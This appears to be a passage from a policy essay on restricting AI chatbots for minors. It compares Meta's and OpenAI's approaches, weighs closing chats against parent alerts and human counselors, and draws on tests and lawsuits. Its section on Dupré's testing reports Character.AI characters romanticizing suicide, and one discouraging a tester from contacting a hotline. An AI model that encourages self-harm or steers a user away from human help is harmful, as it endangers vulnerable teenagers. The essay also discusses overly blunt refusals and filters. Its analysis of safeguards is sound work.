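Meta partly closed open-ended chat to minors in January 2026, when it paused teenagers' access to its AI characters in all its apps and said it would redesign them for younger users. Instagram had previously blocked accounts registered to minors from AI Studio, where users make their own characters. 404 Media's *Instagram is blocking minors from accessing chatbot platform AI Studio* found this by testing several accounts. The January pause came days before a New Mexico trial over whether Meta had done enough to protect minors, according to The American Bazaar. Meta later lost the case.

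Meta withdrew the characters, which have names and personalities, for teenagers but kept Meta AI, its general assistant. A 15-year-old can no longer confide in an invented boyfriend, but she can still ask Meta AI for help with an essay. Since July 2026, Meta may alert a supervising parent if she refers to hurting herself in those chats. A company can therefore restrict the kind of chat most likely to create attachment and still alert parents about what teenagers say in other chats.

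OpenAI has kept open-ended chat for teenagers. Its ChatGPT for Teens has stronger protections around suicide, self-harm and romantic or sexual chats, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Faces Safety Scrutiny After Introducing 'ChatGPT For Teens'* (2026).

### Restriction compared with alerts

| | Ending open-ended chat | Parent alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | Stop for users the company identifies as minors | Can continue until a parent steps in |
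| Privacy of chats | Nobody needs to read them | Software checks them and reviewers read some |
| A teenager with something to disclose | Has to tell someone else or use another chatbot | Can write to the chatbot, and a parent may find out |
| What the company must know | That the user is a minor | Which parent to contact |

Closing open-ended chat to minors can still intrude on users' privacy, because the company may ask for a face scan or an ID. Adults may have to prove their age too, even if they only want to talk to a fictional detective.

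Closing open-ended chat also affects far more people than alerts do. OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of its users, of all ages, show explicit signs of suicidal planning in a given week. If the same rate applied to Character.AI's 2 million minors, that would be 3,000 teenagers, and the other 1,997,000 would lose the chats too. That is a large loss if the only purpose is to prevent suicide, but emotional dependence and sexual content may affect many more than 3,000.

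For teenagers who would disclose a risk, whether closing the chats is better than sending alerts depends on whether the chats do them good. Under the earlier break-even model, closing every chat is better only if the average chat does more harm than the alerts would make up for. The argument for closing the chats is stronger when the alerts are less reliable.

A test in October 2026 gives another reason to doubt that warnings to parents are reliable. Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* describes how the Center for Countering Digital Harm, an advocacy group, linked four ChatGPT accounts registered to 13-year-olds to parent accounts. Its researchers waited at least a day, then asked ChatGPT the same 30 questions from each teen account, covering suicide and self-harm, eating disorders, and drugs. The parent accounts in the United Kingdom and Ireland received a warning within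 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm, but those in the United States and Canada received nothing.

The three-hour delay that OpenAI cited after the Youth AI Safety Institute's test cannot explain those two missing alerts. However, the researchers asked questions instead of posing as a teenager in crisis, so a reviewer could reasonably have seen no acute distress. Four accounts are also too few to estimate how often alerts fail.

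The value of the chats probably varies more between services than between teenagers. Dupré (2026), in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, recalls testing characters on Character.AI whose profiles advertised skill in suicide prevention. They drew users into role-play that romanticized suicide, and one discouraged contact with a hotline and acted offended when the tester wanted human help. A teenager loses little when a company removes a character like that. But Dupré was looking for dangerous characters, and the tests date from shortly after the Garcia suit, so the tests do not represent the typical chat.

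Parents also lost few warnings when Character.AI closed its chats to minors, because the reports they received did not cover what their children wrote. Closing ChatGPT to minors would be harder to justify because it would take away homework help from millions of teenagers and end ChatGPT's alerts to parents.

Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, argues that lawmakers are copying ineffective measures from social media, including age verification and blanket bans, and should focus on transparency, targeted safeguards and parental controls. Koh (2026), in *Mandate age checks on AI chatbots to protect minors*, argues that age checks should be compulsory. Ambrose is right that a ban can cut teenagers off from useful tools, but targeted safeguards for minors, like bans, fail if a company mistakes a 14-year-old for an adult. Alerts to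 parents depend less on age checks, but they protect only families who link their accounts.

### Options in between

Companies could **end only romantic or companion role-play** and leave teenagers with a general assistant, much as Meta has done. Current chatbots may be good enough for this, since those in the SAFE-Teen tests handled emotional dependence much better once told that the user was a teenager.

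This option would do little about conversations like those alleged in the Raine and Habib suits, neither of which centers on a romantic character. Romantic roleplay is also hard to separate from ordinary chat, since a teenager can ask an ordinary assistant to talk like a girlfriend, and a filter strict enough to prevent that will block harmless scenes. One teenager in the Reddit study quit Character.AI after "even hugs started getting blocked."

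Meta AI refuses to discuss self-harm with teenagers beyond directing them to help. This prevents the chatbot from encouraging self-harm or giving dangerous information, as long as the software detects the subject. It does not work well for someone like Jordan, who needed to say a passing thought out loud and might take a refusal to mean that the thought was unspeakable. A short conversation that asks about immediate danger and encourages the teenager to tell an adult would be better, if the company can show that its chatbot handles one safely.

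A referral also has to be consistent with the rest of the chat. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* reports that Character.AI announced measures in 2026 to direct users who express thoughts of self-harm to mental health resources. But showing a hotline number does little good if the character then tells the user not to call, as one did in Dupré's test.

**Handing the conversation to a human counselor** still gives teenagers a place to disclose self-harm, and it replaces the chatbot when its mistakes matter most. The counselor can ask about a plan, find out whether home is safe and help the teenager decide whom to tell. A teenager who would never phone a hotline might keep typing in the same window, though some will leave when they learn a person has joined.

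The main obstacle is staffing. If the 3,000 teenagers in the example each talked to a counselor for 45 minutes, the company would need 2,250 hours of counseling a week, or 75 counselors each talking with teenagers for 30 hours. False flags would add to those hours, and many of the chats would be at night. Character.AI, which cited high costs when it filed for bankruptcy, might not have been able to afford the counselors, but OpenAI and Meta have far more money. They could start with teenagers who describe a plan, and alert a safe adult if the teenager refuses the counselor or stops replying.
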